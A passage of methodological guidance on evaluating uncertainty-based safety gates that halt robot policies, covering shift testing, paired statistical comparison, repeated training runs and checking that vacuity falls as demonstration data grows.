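3. Test several kinds of change and report them separately. These should include dangerous new objects, harmless new surroundings, faulty sensors, manipulated inputs and familiar situations that are dangerous. Leave at least one kind out of all earlier tuning. Record missed hazards, false halts, the share of stops that began in time, and the harm and unfinished tasks with the gate switched on.

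4. Run all the gates on the same situations and compare them case by case. Suppose vacuity misses 10 of 300 hazards and entropy misses 20. As two separate groups of tests, this difference could plausibly be chance (p = 0.06). If both gates miss the same six hazards, however, vacuity alone misses four and entropy alone misses 14, which is stronger evidence of a real difference (p = 0.03).

5. Train each policy several times from different starting weights, and calibrate its threshold each time. One established method in Sournac and colleagues' benchmark had an average accuracy of 47.7% on manipulated images over three runs, with a standard deviation of 7.8 percentage points. A single run could have made it look much better or much worse than its rivals.

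6. Measure evidence as the data grows. Train separate policies to completion on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 demonstrations, and leave one kind of situation, such as stairs, out of all three sets. Vacuity should fall on new examples of the situations that the demonstrations cover and stay high on stairs. Then add a few demonstrations with stairs, and later more. Vacuity on stairs should now fall too, while it stays high for other things the robot has never seen. If a network fails this test, the designer can't count on more demonstrations to reduce the number of halts.
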